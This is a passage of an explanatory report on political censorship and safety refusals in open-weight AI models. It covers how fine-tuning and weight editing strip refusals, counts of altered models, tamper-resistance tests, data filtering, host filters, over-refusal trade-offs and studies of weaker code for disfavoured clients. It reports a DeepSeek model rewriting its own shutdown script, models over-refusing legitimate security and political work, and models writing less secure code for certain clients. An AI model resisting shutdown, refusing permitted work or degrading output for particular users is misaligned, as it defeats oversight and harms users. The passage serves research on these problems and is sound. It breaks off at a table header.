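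Murphy and colleagues measured the outcome with a benchmark that scores models on how specific and convincing their help with harmful requests is. Before the training, all four models refused nearly every request, and Gemini had the highest harmfulness score, at 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

The team combined fine-tuning with a prompting technique, so the figures overstate what fine-tuning would do alone. But across more than 30 variants of the attack, even the request that the models refused most often was answered seven times. In July 2025, FAR.AI added a note calling these results intermediate and referring readers to a full paper. The closed models tested date from 2024, so the scores don't show how well current fine-tuning services are protected.

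Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the closed models' replies would have stopped the attacks they used, though they know of no method that would guarantee safety against more sophisticated ones. A company can also shut down an altered copy that it hosts. DeepSeek can't filter the replies of a distilled model on somebody else's computer or shut it down.

Further training can remove both political censorship and safety refusals because it changes the weights that hold them. Developers have stronger reasons to make safety refusals last than any other kind, so carelessness or half-hearted effort by Chinese companies does not explain why political censorship is fragile.

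### How many altered models there are

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, by searching for names, labels and descriptions that suggest someone has removed a model's restrictions. By 9 September 2025, it had found 8,608 repositories, most holding a single model, from 1,303 accounts. The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total.

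The altered models made up only roughly 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site at the time. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, because someone who runs it on a rented server may download it again each time. No download figure was available for 837 of the repositories. The search terms also included "roleplay", which will have brought in some models that nobody altered to remove refusals.

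Five uploader accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads of altered models, and twenty for 85.8%. The largest account, apparently run by one person, hosted 1,593 repositories. One would expect this concentration if an alteration has to be made only once. The number of new altered models jumped after major open-weight models were released, which suggests that the same people were waiting for the next release.

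Sokhansanj then put 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the altered models and to five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered models. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its verdicts on compliance matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of a sample of 300. That is a much better check than most of the studies of political censorship report.

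The five unaltered models can't include the original of each of the 20 altered ones, so this isn't a strict before-and-after comparison. Some prompts also ask for things that European or Chinese AI rules would forbid, rather than for dangerous acts. But a gap of 60 points leaves little doubt that most of the altered models behave as their names suggest.

Altering a model has also become cheaper. Sokhansanj cites a team that in 2024 stripped most of the safety training from a 70B model for under $200. In May 2026 NPR reported that software can now do this automatically in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but that anybody with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

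Hugging Face then listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, which edits the weights so that the model can no longer refuse. It had listed about 600 in 2024. Many of the 6,000 are probably also among Sokhansanj's 8,608, so the two counts shouldn't be added.

In December 2026, Tech Times UK's *Millions Flock to Uncensored AI as Developers Tear Down Chatbot Safety Guardrails* reported more than 1,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen4-35B, with over 10 million downloads. That is almost a quarter of the downloads Sokhansanj recorded for all altered models up to September 2025.

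These counts don't show what people want the models for or separate political censorship from safety refusals. Tech Times UK mentions developers who want fewer refusals in technical work. NPR's examples include cybersecurity research, police simulations of terrorist attacks, pornography, and a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. Casademunt and colleagues found that a model altered only to stop refusing may still state falsehoods.

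### What removal costs in ability

The ease of altering a model matters more because the reported losses in performance are mostly small. A separate Featherless listing (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3.8-27B, altered in August to remove refusals, scored 2.1 percentage points below the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The maker of the altered version took this measurement itself and had an incentive to choose a flattering test.

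Perplexity reported even smaller differences for R1 1776. On three of four public benchmarks, its scores were within a few tenths of a point of the original's. On the fourth, the AIME 2024 mathematics test, it scored 79.8% and the original scored 80.96%, a difference of about a third of one problem. Hirundo, another company that sells such alterations, found that its version of a Qwen coding model wrote working programs about as often as the original on ten tasks. The developer of the failed Qwen3.8-27B attempt called that model's abilities "untouched", but checked them with only three questions.

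Some losses are larger. García-Ferrero and colleagues' steering lowered a large Qwen model's score on engineering questions by about nine points. In *Illusory Safety*, one altered copy of the distilled R1 model looked like the most successful of all, with a harmfulness score above 93% from an automated judge and only 1.7% refusals. When Murphy and colleagues read its answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning altogether and that the answers were much worse.

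General benchmarks can also miss damage confined to the subjects the alteration targeted. MMLU and AIME contain no questions about Qin Yongmin. R1 1776 kept nearly all of its score in mathematics, but two judges preferred the original R1's answers on Chinese politics, the only subject Perplexity had set out to improve.

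## Controls that are harder to undo

Censorship is easier to remove from a downloaded model because the model has usually already learned the facts it withholds. Developers who want a control to last can try keeping those facts out of the training text, training the weights to resist alteration, strengthening the refusals, or filtering traffic on their own computers. Of these, only leaving facts out has made withheld information much harder to restore in a downloaded model, and the evidence for that comes from experimental models trained without certain scientific knowledge.

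### One-sided training text

Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its text. Suppose 100 passages about a protest contain the same sentence, which ends with "massacre" in 90 of them and "riot" in 10. Training loss is lowest when the model gives "massacre" a probability of 0.9. If a censor deletes 85 of the 90 "massacre" passages before the developer collects the text, that probability falls to 5/15, or about 0.33. The model will then usually write "riot", although nobody trained it to refuse anything. Publishing 170 more passages that say "riot" would have the same effect as the deletions.

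Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of influence through six studies in *State media control influences large language models*, which *Nature* published in July. They first compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models, with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million of the documents (1.64%) shared long stretches of wording with those articles, around 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword.

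Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites to keep this material out would still miss most of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorised. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web.

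Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained little Chinese. They trained separate copies on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. The table summarises the copies' answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese after training on 64,000 documents.

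| Additional training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its political system is a hybrid |
| Government-scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The effect was strongest in Chinese and also appeared in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. This suggested a test for commercial models. If a model has learned from state media, its answers should favour the Chinese government more when the questions are in Chinese.

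The researchers put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English and translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they did so about half the time. With a language model as judge, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model showed the larger gap. Questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese websites produced the same pattern.

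The last study covered 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English.

These results are good evidence that state media affects models whose developers the state doesn't control, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is. The percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, even if only slightly. The comparison between languages also can't separate the effect of state media from that of other Chinese writing, which may be friendlier to China for other reasons. Only the Llama experiment isolates the effect of the text, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

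They didn't test how hard the slant is to remove, but if training on 6,400 articles can slant a model, a similar amount of training can probably reverse it. Someone who downloads the model will find it harder to notice the slant than to remove it.

Whether American models refuse a political request can also depend on the country it concerns. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests that Meta's Oversight Board ran on ten commercial models. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism when the target was in a country with restrictive speech laws, and 14% when it was in a freer one. The testers were in Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump.

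Training text is unlikely to fully explain those refusals. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, even though their developers presumably draw on much the same public web as the others. Differences in post-training more likely explain the variation.

### Leaving knowledge out

A model that never learned a fact can't reveal it when someone removes its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how long models stay ignorant of weapons-related biology. For safety, they tested the models on less dangerous facts from the same fields.

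The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model received all the text. For the others, they first searched the documents for a list of technical terms. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In the final phase, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the term search would have removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

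The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, without showing the models the alternatives. Their scores on other subjects didn't noticeably fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in around 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning it at the end, whereas earlier defences added in post-training usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened one of the best of those earlier defences, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

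The difference makes sense because a suppressed fact is still in the weights and needs only a little training to become usable again. If the fact is missing, the model has to learn it from documents, along with the related facts that make it useful.

The attack's ten thousand training steps took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The test stopped there, so nobody knows how much more training the attack would have needed to succeed. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computation. The collection they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create.

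Political facts would be much easier to put back, because anyone can download accounts of the Tiananmen Square massacre from Wikipedia or newspaper archives. A developer would also struggle to delete every such account from a collection of web pages in many languages. Chinese developers don't seem to have managed it, since Casademunt and colleagues recovered many suppressed facts from Chinese models without teaching the models those facts.

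Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models could use it. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted subjects, largely prevented this. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage.

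Filtering may also do little to control a model's attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text with toxic and harmful content removed, and found that they weren't consistently harder to alter than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because a model can be toxic or willing to help with a crime without precise knowledge, whereas precise facts depend on a small number of documents. By the same reasoning, filtering could keep a model ignorant of a particular dissident but could not make its praise for the government permanent.

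The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the real biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better. Their result doesn't rule out that this method could plant a consistent political myth, which may be easier to learn than thousands of unrelated errors.

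### More selective filters

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted documents but deleted more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it deleted was unwanted. A looser filter would keep more of the harmless text but also more of the unwanted text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, and tested the method on medicine. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing documents. The method became more effective as models grew, across a hundredfold range of sizes. In the largest model, it caused what they call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text, which means the filtered model was roughly as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained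 with a seven-thousandth of the computation.

A developer could also let the model learn the unwanted subject but confine it to certain weights, then delete those weights before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* recommends this approach because the labels don't have to be as accurate. In earlier work that it cites, the method still worked when developers had labelled only half of the harmful examples. The model apparently stores what it learns from similar unlabelled text in the same weights.

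All of these methods require the developer to decide before or during pretraining what the model should not know. If the list of forbidden subjects grows after that, as it often does in political censorship, the developer has to retrain the model or rely on post-training.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in place and tries to make the refusals survive further training. Ordinary safety training considers only how the model behaves with its current weights. A tamper-resistant method may also simulate an attacker's changes and penalise the model if it becomes harmful after them. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights *w* that minimise

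(loss of usefulness at *w*) + *λ* × (harmfulness after an attacker alters *w*)

where *λ* sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. The weakness of this approach is that the developer can simulate only some attacks, while a real attacker can choose a different one or train for longer.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, built *TamperBench* to compare such defences under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to about 8 billion weights. Other researchers had trained five of these, all versions of one Llama model, to resist attacks.

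The team altered each model in nine ways. Two methods fine-tuned it on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one changed its internal activity without changing its weights. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and selected the most harmful result that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. An automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its help was.

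Every model, including those with defences, had a worst-case score above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a company that adapts a model for its own work can accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

The best-performing defence, TAR, lowered the Llama model's worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. It also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18, before anyone had attacked the model. Part of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. Questions on this test have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 0.1.

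Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Two left the Llama models' knowledge scores at 0.07 to 0.09, no better than guessing, and the models still became harmful when attacked. Most of the other defences barely changed the outcome.

Some defences did work against a weak attack. In an attack limited to 64 training steps, with only 2% of the training data harmful, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of an altered Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength attack, no version of the two defences tested this way kept the score below 0.82. Such training might protect against careless adaptation, or against a customer who can slip only a few harmful examples past a company's checks, but it offers little protection against someone who has the weights and chooses all the data.

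Judging a model by the most harmful of 40 attempts is demanding but fair for a public release, because an attacker can also try many settings and keep the best. Preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no safer. An altered Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, while the small version scored 0.83 under the same kind of attack.

Hossain says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model will stay safe. The experiments tested safety refusals, not political censorship. A developer could try to protect political refusals in the same way, but these results give no reason to expect those refusals to last longer.

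### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Huawei and Zhejiang University took a more conventional approach with DeepSeek-R1-Safe, announced in September 2025. It is a version of R1 with additional post-training to meet the Chinese government's standards. Reuters' *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* gives the main results, all of which come from Huawei.

| Test | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Plain requests for harmful or forbidden content | nearly 100% blocked |
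| Disguised requests, such as role-play or coded text | 40% blocked |
| Overall defence score | 83% |
| Loss of performance compared with R1 | less than 1% |

Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules*, puts the model's success rate at blocking disguised requests at "over 40%", so the exact figure is uncertain, but more than half of these requests may have got through. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of getting through, a user who tried three disguises would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

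The overall score depends on the mix of requests. If it is an average of the first two results, about 72% of the test requests must have been plain, and more disguised ones would have lowered the score. Huawei also reported that the model did 8% to 15% better than several others, including the original R1. If those are percentage points, the others scored between 68% and 75%, so much of the measured protection existed before the additional training.

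The near-total success rate on plain requests covers 14 kinds of threat, including politically sensitive content, toxic speech and incitement to crime, so it doesn't measure political censorship alone. The small loss of performance is plausible because R1 already had similar restrictions and standard benchmarks contain few political questions.

The disguised requests tested what users can do with prompts. They don't measure how well the restriction would survive further training, and TamperBench's results give little reason to expect it to survive.

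### Filters on the host's computers

Users can't alter a service-layer filter the way they can alter a model's weights, because they never get access to it. The filter can also check search results and answers as well as questions, so it may catch a disguised request that fooled the model. The forbidden words may appear in the answer even if the question looks innocent.

Chinese companies rely on such filters partly because the authorities can close a service that breaks the rules. Ablove and colleagues mention two services that the authorities reportedly ordered to shut down in July 2023 for offering generative AI without meeting the legal requirements.

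To find out where the filters act, the researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive queries. They asked five chatbots each query in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated the whole set five times in March 2025. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions very consistently from one run to the next, but blocked answers much less consistently. A filter that searches for particular content would produce this pattern, because the question stays the same while the model words its answer differently each time.

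A host that checks the complete answer before displaying it keeps the user waiting, but one that displays each word as the model writes it may show forbidden material before the filter reacts. The researchers sometimes saw part or all of an answer appear before an error message replaced it. Some services also sent search results or nearly complete answers to the user's computer without displaying them, as happened with Qwen's hidden answer about Xi Jinping.

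A host can keep much of the control outside the weights. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, hardly ever refused when run privately but was much stricter on the company's website. Naseh and colleagues give no refusal rate for the website and couldn't see how it restricted answers, so hidden instructions to the model may have contributed as well as a filter. Alibaba's later downloadable models don't all follow this pattern, since Interpretic AI found heavy censorship in Qwen3.8-27B itself.

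Downloaded weights do not include the provider's filters, so a private copy of a model can be less safe than the hosted service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) reports a test of a DeepSeek model by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

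About a week after that result, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. A model that is acceptable behind filters will no longer automatically qualify for download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says the policy includes restrictions on opening weights. Withholding the weights is the most reliable way to keep a filter in place, but it also prevents everyone else from inspecting the model, running it privately or building on it.

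### Missing knowledge and legitimate users

When a developer leaves knowledge out of a model, someone with bad intentions who wants to add it back must find the right documents and retrain the model, which is harder than removing a refusal. But a doctor, student or historian with a legitimate question can't get that knowledge from the model either, even by rewording the question.

O'Brien and colleagues note that the host of a closed model could give trusted users a database of the missing material, because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. This would work for a vaccine researcher who knows what to ask for and can prove who they are. It is less useful for political history, where the people most affected may not know an event happened. A state that wanted to hide the event would also have no reason to supply the database.

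Users who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere. A model that lacks the relevant facts may give a vague answer or a wrong guess, and both look like ordinary model weaknesses. A model trained on one-sided text may even give a fluent, detailed answer. Waight and colleagues warn that a model can present a government's message as neutral information, because the reader no longer sees where it came from.

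Outsiders also have trouble detecting such gaps. O'Brien and colleagues could measure their filter's effect because they had trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text, but nobody outside a company has such a model to compare with its commercial one. The training text is usually secret too. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires its data. The company says that it filters public text, but an outsider who finds a gap in one of its models can't tell whether DeepSeek deleted the pages, a censor had already removed them from the web, or the model failed to learn them.

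## The cost to usefulness

An embedded restriction can make a model less useful even to people who never try to get around it. The model may refuse legitimate requests, give false or incomplete answers, or perform worse on unrelated tasks. Developers who build on the model also have to test for these problems.

### Refusing legitimate requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless or legitimate request. Yadav and colleagues count political censorship as a form of it, because the model refuses prompts that aren't harmful in themselves.

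Safety training also causes over-refusal, especially in computer security, where people who repair flaws use much the same vocabulary as people who exploit them. King of Computer Media's *U.S. developers say that Codex and Fable refused to fix security vulnerabilities* (2026) relays a complaint that two American systems refused to make such repairs, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 made them. This evidence is anecdotal, and Chinese models have refused similar work too. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a study by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, reports that MiniMax M2.5 consistently refused to check a US weapons system's code for security flaws.

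To measure over-refusal, researchers write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. They also need genuinely harmful requests, since a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. This gives two rates:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

missed-harm rate = harmful requests answered ÷ all harmful requests

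Both rates depend on who decides what is harmless and what counts as a refusal. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4o sort replies into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers and failures. Its labels matched the majority vote of three model judges 97% of the time for a Llama model but only 86% for OLMo. GPT-4o was one of those three judges, which inflates both figures.

A missing answer isn't always a refusal. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), a study of code security, got code from DeepSeek's R1 for only 43% of its programming prompts and none from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Both are reasoning models, and the test limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, so they may have hit the limit before reaching the answer.

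Liu and colleagues measured how often models refused lawful political requests. These refusals count as over-refusals, and the Chinese models' rates ranged from 24.0% to 86.1% depending on which place the request named. A single over-refusal rate therefore means little unless we know which requests the testers used.

Booz Allen also used matched requests. It asked models to build tools for US agencies, with one version aimed at China and another at Russia. In one pair, it requested software to detect a group of Chinese state hackers in one version and a Russian group in the other. According to *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*, the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". But its chart of refusal rates on China-related tasks shows no model above 80%, so "all" must be wrong if the chart covers the same requests.

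### The refusal threshold

A developer can't bring both error rates to zero, because a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question in the same words. Suppose a model could estimate the probability *p* that a request is harmful. Let *H* be the damage from answering a harmful request and *B* the loss from refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is better than answering if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

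If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, the model should refuse whenever *p* is above 1%. Of the requests at that threshold, 99 in 100 are legitimate. This policy may be sensible for biological weapons, where *H* is enormous.

Political censorship distorts the calculation. A Chinese company that could lose its service over one forbidden answer also faces a large *H*, but that loss falls on the company, and the answer may harm no one else. Users bear most of the loss from an unnecessary refusal. The company therefore has a reason to refuse far more often than its users would want.

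If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate model refuses will be legitimate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the model refuses 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the others. It will refuse 99 harmful requests and 999 legitimate ones. Now suppose the developer loosens the threshold, and the model answers half of those 999 legitimate requests but also four more harmful ones. The change is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is less than about 125 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal.

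Real models don't calculate *p* explicitly, but their internal activity produces a similar trade-off. When Joad and colleagues pushed a model's activity along any of 11 refusal directions, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. A developer can get a model to answer fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones only by making it better at telling the two apart.

### Partial answers

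A flat refusal gives the user no help, even if most of the request is harmless. Some developers have therefore begun training models to give the safe part of an answer and explain what they are leaving out. OpenAI introduced this approach with GPT-5 in August 2025, calling it "safe completions". Someone who asks which cleaning products produce toxic gas can learn which ones never to mix and what to do after breathing the fumes, without learning how to make the gas in large amounts.

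A partial answer is most valuable for requests near the threshold. In the earlier example, *H* is 99, *B* is 1 and *p* is 1%, so answering and refusing each have an expected loss of 0.99. If a partial answer would do 5 units of damage when the request is harmful and deprive a legitimate user of 0.3 units of benefit, its expected loss would be 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.35. The developer also doesn't have to judge the user's intentions as precisely, because the safe part of the answer is acceptable whoever is asking.

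Yadav and colleagues count only complete refusals in their refusal rate, so a developer could lower the rate by replacing refusals with nearly empty answers. They also found that putting political prompts into a hypothetical scenario with an ethical dilemma could increase refusals, so users can't rely on rephrasing to get past an overcautious model.

A partial answer on a political subject can easily become soft censorship if the model doesn't tell the user that something is missing. False answers, which Pan and Xu found to be common, can spread further than refusals, because a student may put one in an essay or a company may pass one on to customers.

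### Insecure code for Tibet

Restricting political answers might also damage work that isn't political. The best-known evidence is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike of the code that R1 writes for different clients.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. They gave R1 each task with each of 121 versions of a standing instruction. The plainest version told R1 only that it was a code-generating assistant, while the others added whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested, or 250 per version of the instruction. They ran R1's weights directly, so DeepSeek's own filters couldn't have affected the results.

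R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of programs when the instruction named no client. The share with severe vulnerabilities was 27.2% when the instruction named an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of "almost 50%", a generous rounding of a relative increase of about 43%. The absolute increase was 8.2 percentage points, or roughly 20 more flawed programs in 250.

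The mention of Tibet may not account for all of that rise, because the instruction also mentioned an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports earlier figures from the same research, in which 22.8% of programs for industrial control systems had flaws. If those prompts named no place, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 percentage points. Two groups of 250 would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in four.

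CrowdStrike also doesn't explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons. It reports that several of the 120 additions to the plain instruction produced significantly different results, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. But about six would look significant at the usual 5% level even if none had any effect. CrowdStrike could have made a stronger case by averaging over all the programs for each place or group, which would be much more reliable than one striking example. The list of instructions suggests that the researchers combined each place or group with 12 kinds of client, giving 3,000 programs for Tibet alone.

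Some of the differences are probably real, though. Tom's Hardware reports a flaw rate of 42.1% for programs requested on behalf of the Islamic State, which is hard to attribute to chance. But training a model not to help the Islamic State isn't specific to Chinese censorship, since developers everywhere train models not to help terrorists. If R1 writes worse code for groups it was trained not to help, safety training could have the same side effect as political training.

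CrowdStrike used a language model as a judge to score each program's security from 1 to 5. A human analyst scored 85 of the programs, and the judge was right about which ones were vulnerable 91% of the time. Its 9% error rate doesn't by itself invalidate the 8.2-point effect, even though it is larger. If the judge mislabelled 9% of both secure and insecure programs regardless of client, a true gap of 10 points would show up as 10 × (1 − 2 × 0.09) = 8.2 points. The greater risk is that the judge, like R1, is affected by the words "Falun Gong" in a program, and CrowdStrike doesn't report checking for this.

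R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, sometimes including pieces of code, and then replied with a one-sentence apology. These refusals deny users ordinary software because of who they are.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike's researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page and see users' private data. The researchers repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 protected passwords badly or not at all. The flaws in a website for football fans were much milder. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of repetitions or a flaw rate for the football site, so the size of the difference is unclear.

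### Was it a side effect of censorship training?

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. VentureBeat went much further in its coverage, writing "DeepSeek knew. It built it." CrowdStrike suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association then affected its code. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it behave badly elsewhere.

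CrowdStrike didn't test its explanation, and one of its own results fits that explanation poorly. A 70B Llama model distilled from R1 often showed stronger effects than R1, although Naseh and colleagues found almost no political censorship in the distilled models. Other researchers found more, so this evidence is not decisive. Differences in the training text could also explain the effects, because it will contain far more good code written for American companies than for Tibetan ones. CrowdStrike also sells protection against insecure software, which gives it an interest in alarming results.

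In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the forum user gersonkroiz describes trying to repeat CrowdStrike's study with a colleague. They tried several approaches, including telling R1 that its employer promoted Falun Gong, but none reproduced the effect. However, their automated judge rated about 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable even without a political trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, which left little room for the rate to rise. They also lacked a background in security, and CrowdStrike hadn't published every detail of its design, so the failure is only weak evidence against the original finding.

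Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran tested whether naming an ordinary industry in a prompt changes the security of the code a model writes. They gave seven models nine tasks, each in a plain version and in versions set in eight sectors such as nuclear power, defence and health care. Across 5,355 runs, automatic security checks flagged 14.0% of the programs from plain prompts and 11.4% of those from industry prompts, a difference that chance could explain. Results for two everyday sectors, online shopping and online education, were much the same as for the critical ones.

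This makes it less likely that merely mentioning a client affects a model's code. But the test included no political groups, and its checks were crude. The researchers inspected 90 programs from the six tasks where the checks had found nothing, and 24 were vulnerable.

### Code for American clients

Booz Allen's May 2026 study tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told that the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The score didn't change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude.

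The Kimi result suggests that political training doesn't necessarily make code worse, since Kimi refused politically sensitive tasks much as the other Chinese models did. The link was more visible in MiniMax, which quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the requested program anyway, calling six software components that did not exist. Perhaps a model that is close to refusing also does worse work when it complies, but this was a single run.

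Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, mainly because of refusals. It gives no margins of error for the percentages, and a relative change in a score is weak evidence of how many programs an attacker could break. The company acknowledges that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, but it still calls for a ban on Chinese models in government work and critical infrastructure, and promotes its own testing.

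Fox News asked outside researchers about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the evidence didn't support the study's causal claims and that real government employees were unlikely to announce themselves this way. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the flaws were probably a side effect of political training and "not that large in practice". Heim also pointed out that a coding agent can learn who it is working for without being told, for example from a licence notice at the top of an existing file.

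Hirundo, which sells altered models, ran a narrower test in October 2026 with a better measure of security (Luria 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*). The company had Qwen3-Coder-30B build the same web service many times, changing only the client's name. Users of the service could register, log in and store a private text. Hirundo then ran each program, attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted it as hackable only if an attack worked.

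*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that 70% of the programs written for a US defence contractor were hackable, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone else's private texts, compared with about a third for neutral clients. These figures come from 190 programs for each named client and 380 for two neutral instructions. Asking for secure code did not help the US contractor. In a smaller set of programs with that request, 74% of the contractor's were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral clients.

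The table compares the results for which the flaw rates are available.

| Study | Model | Change of client | Flawed programs | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
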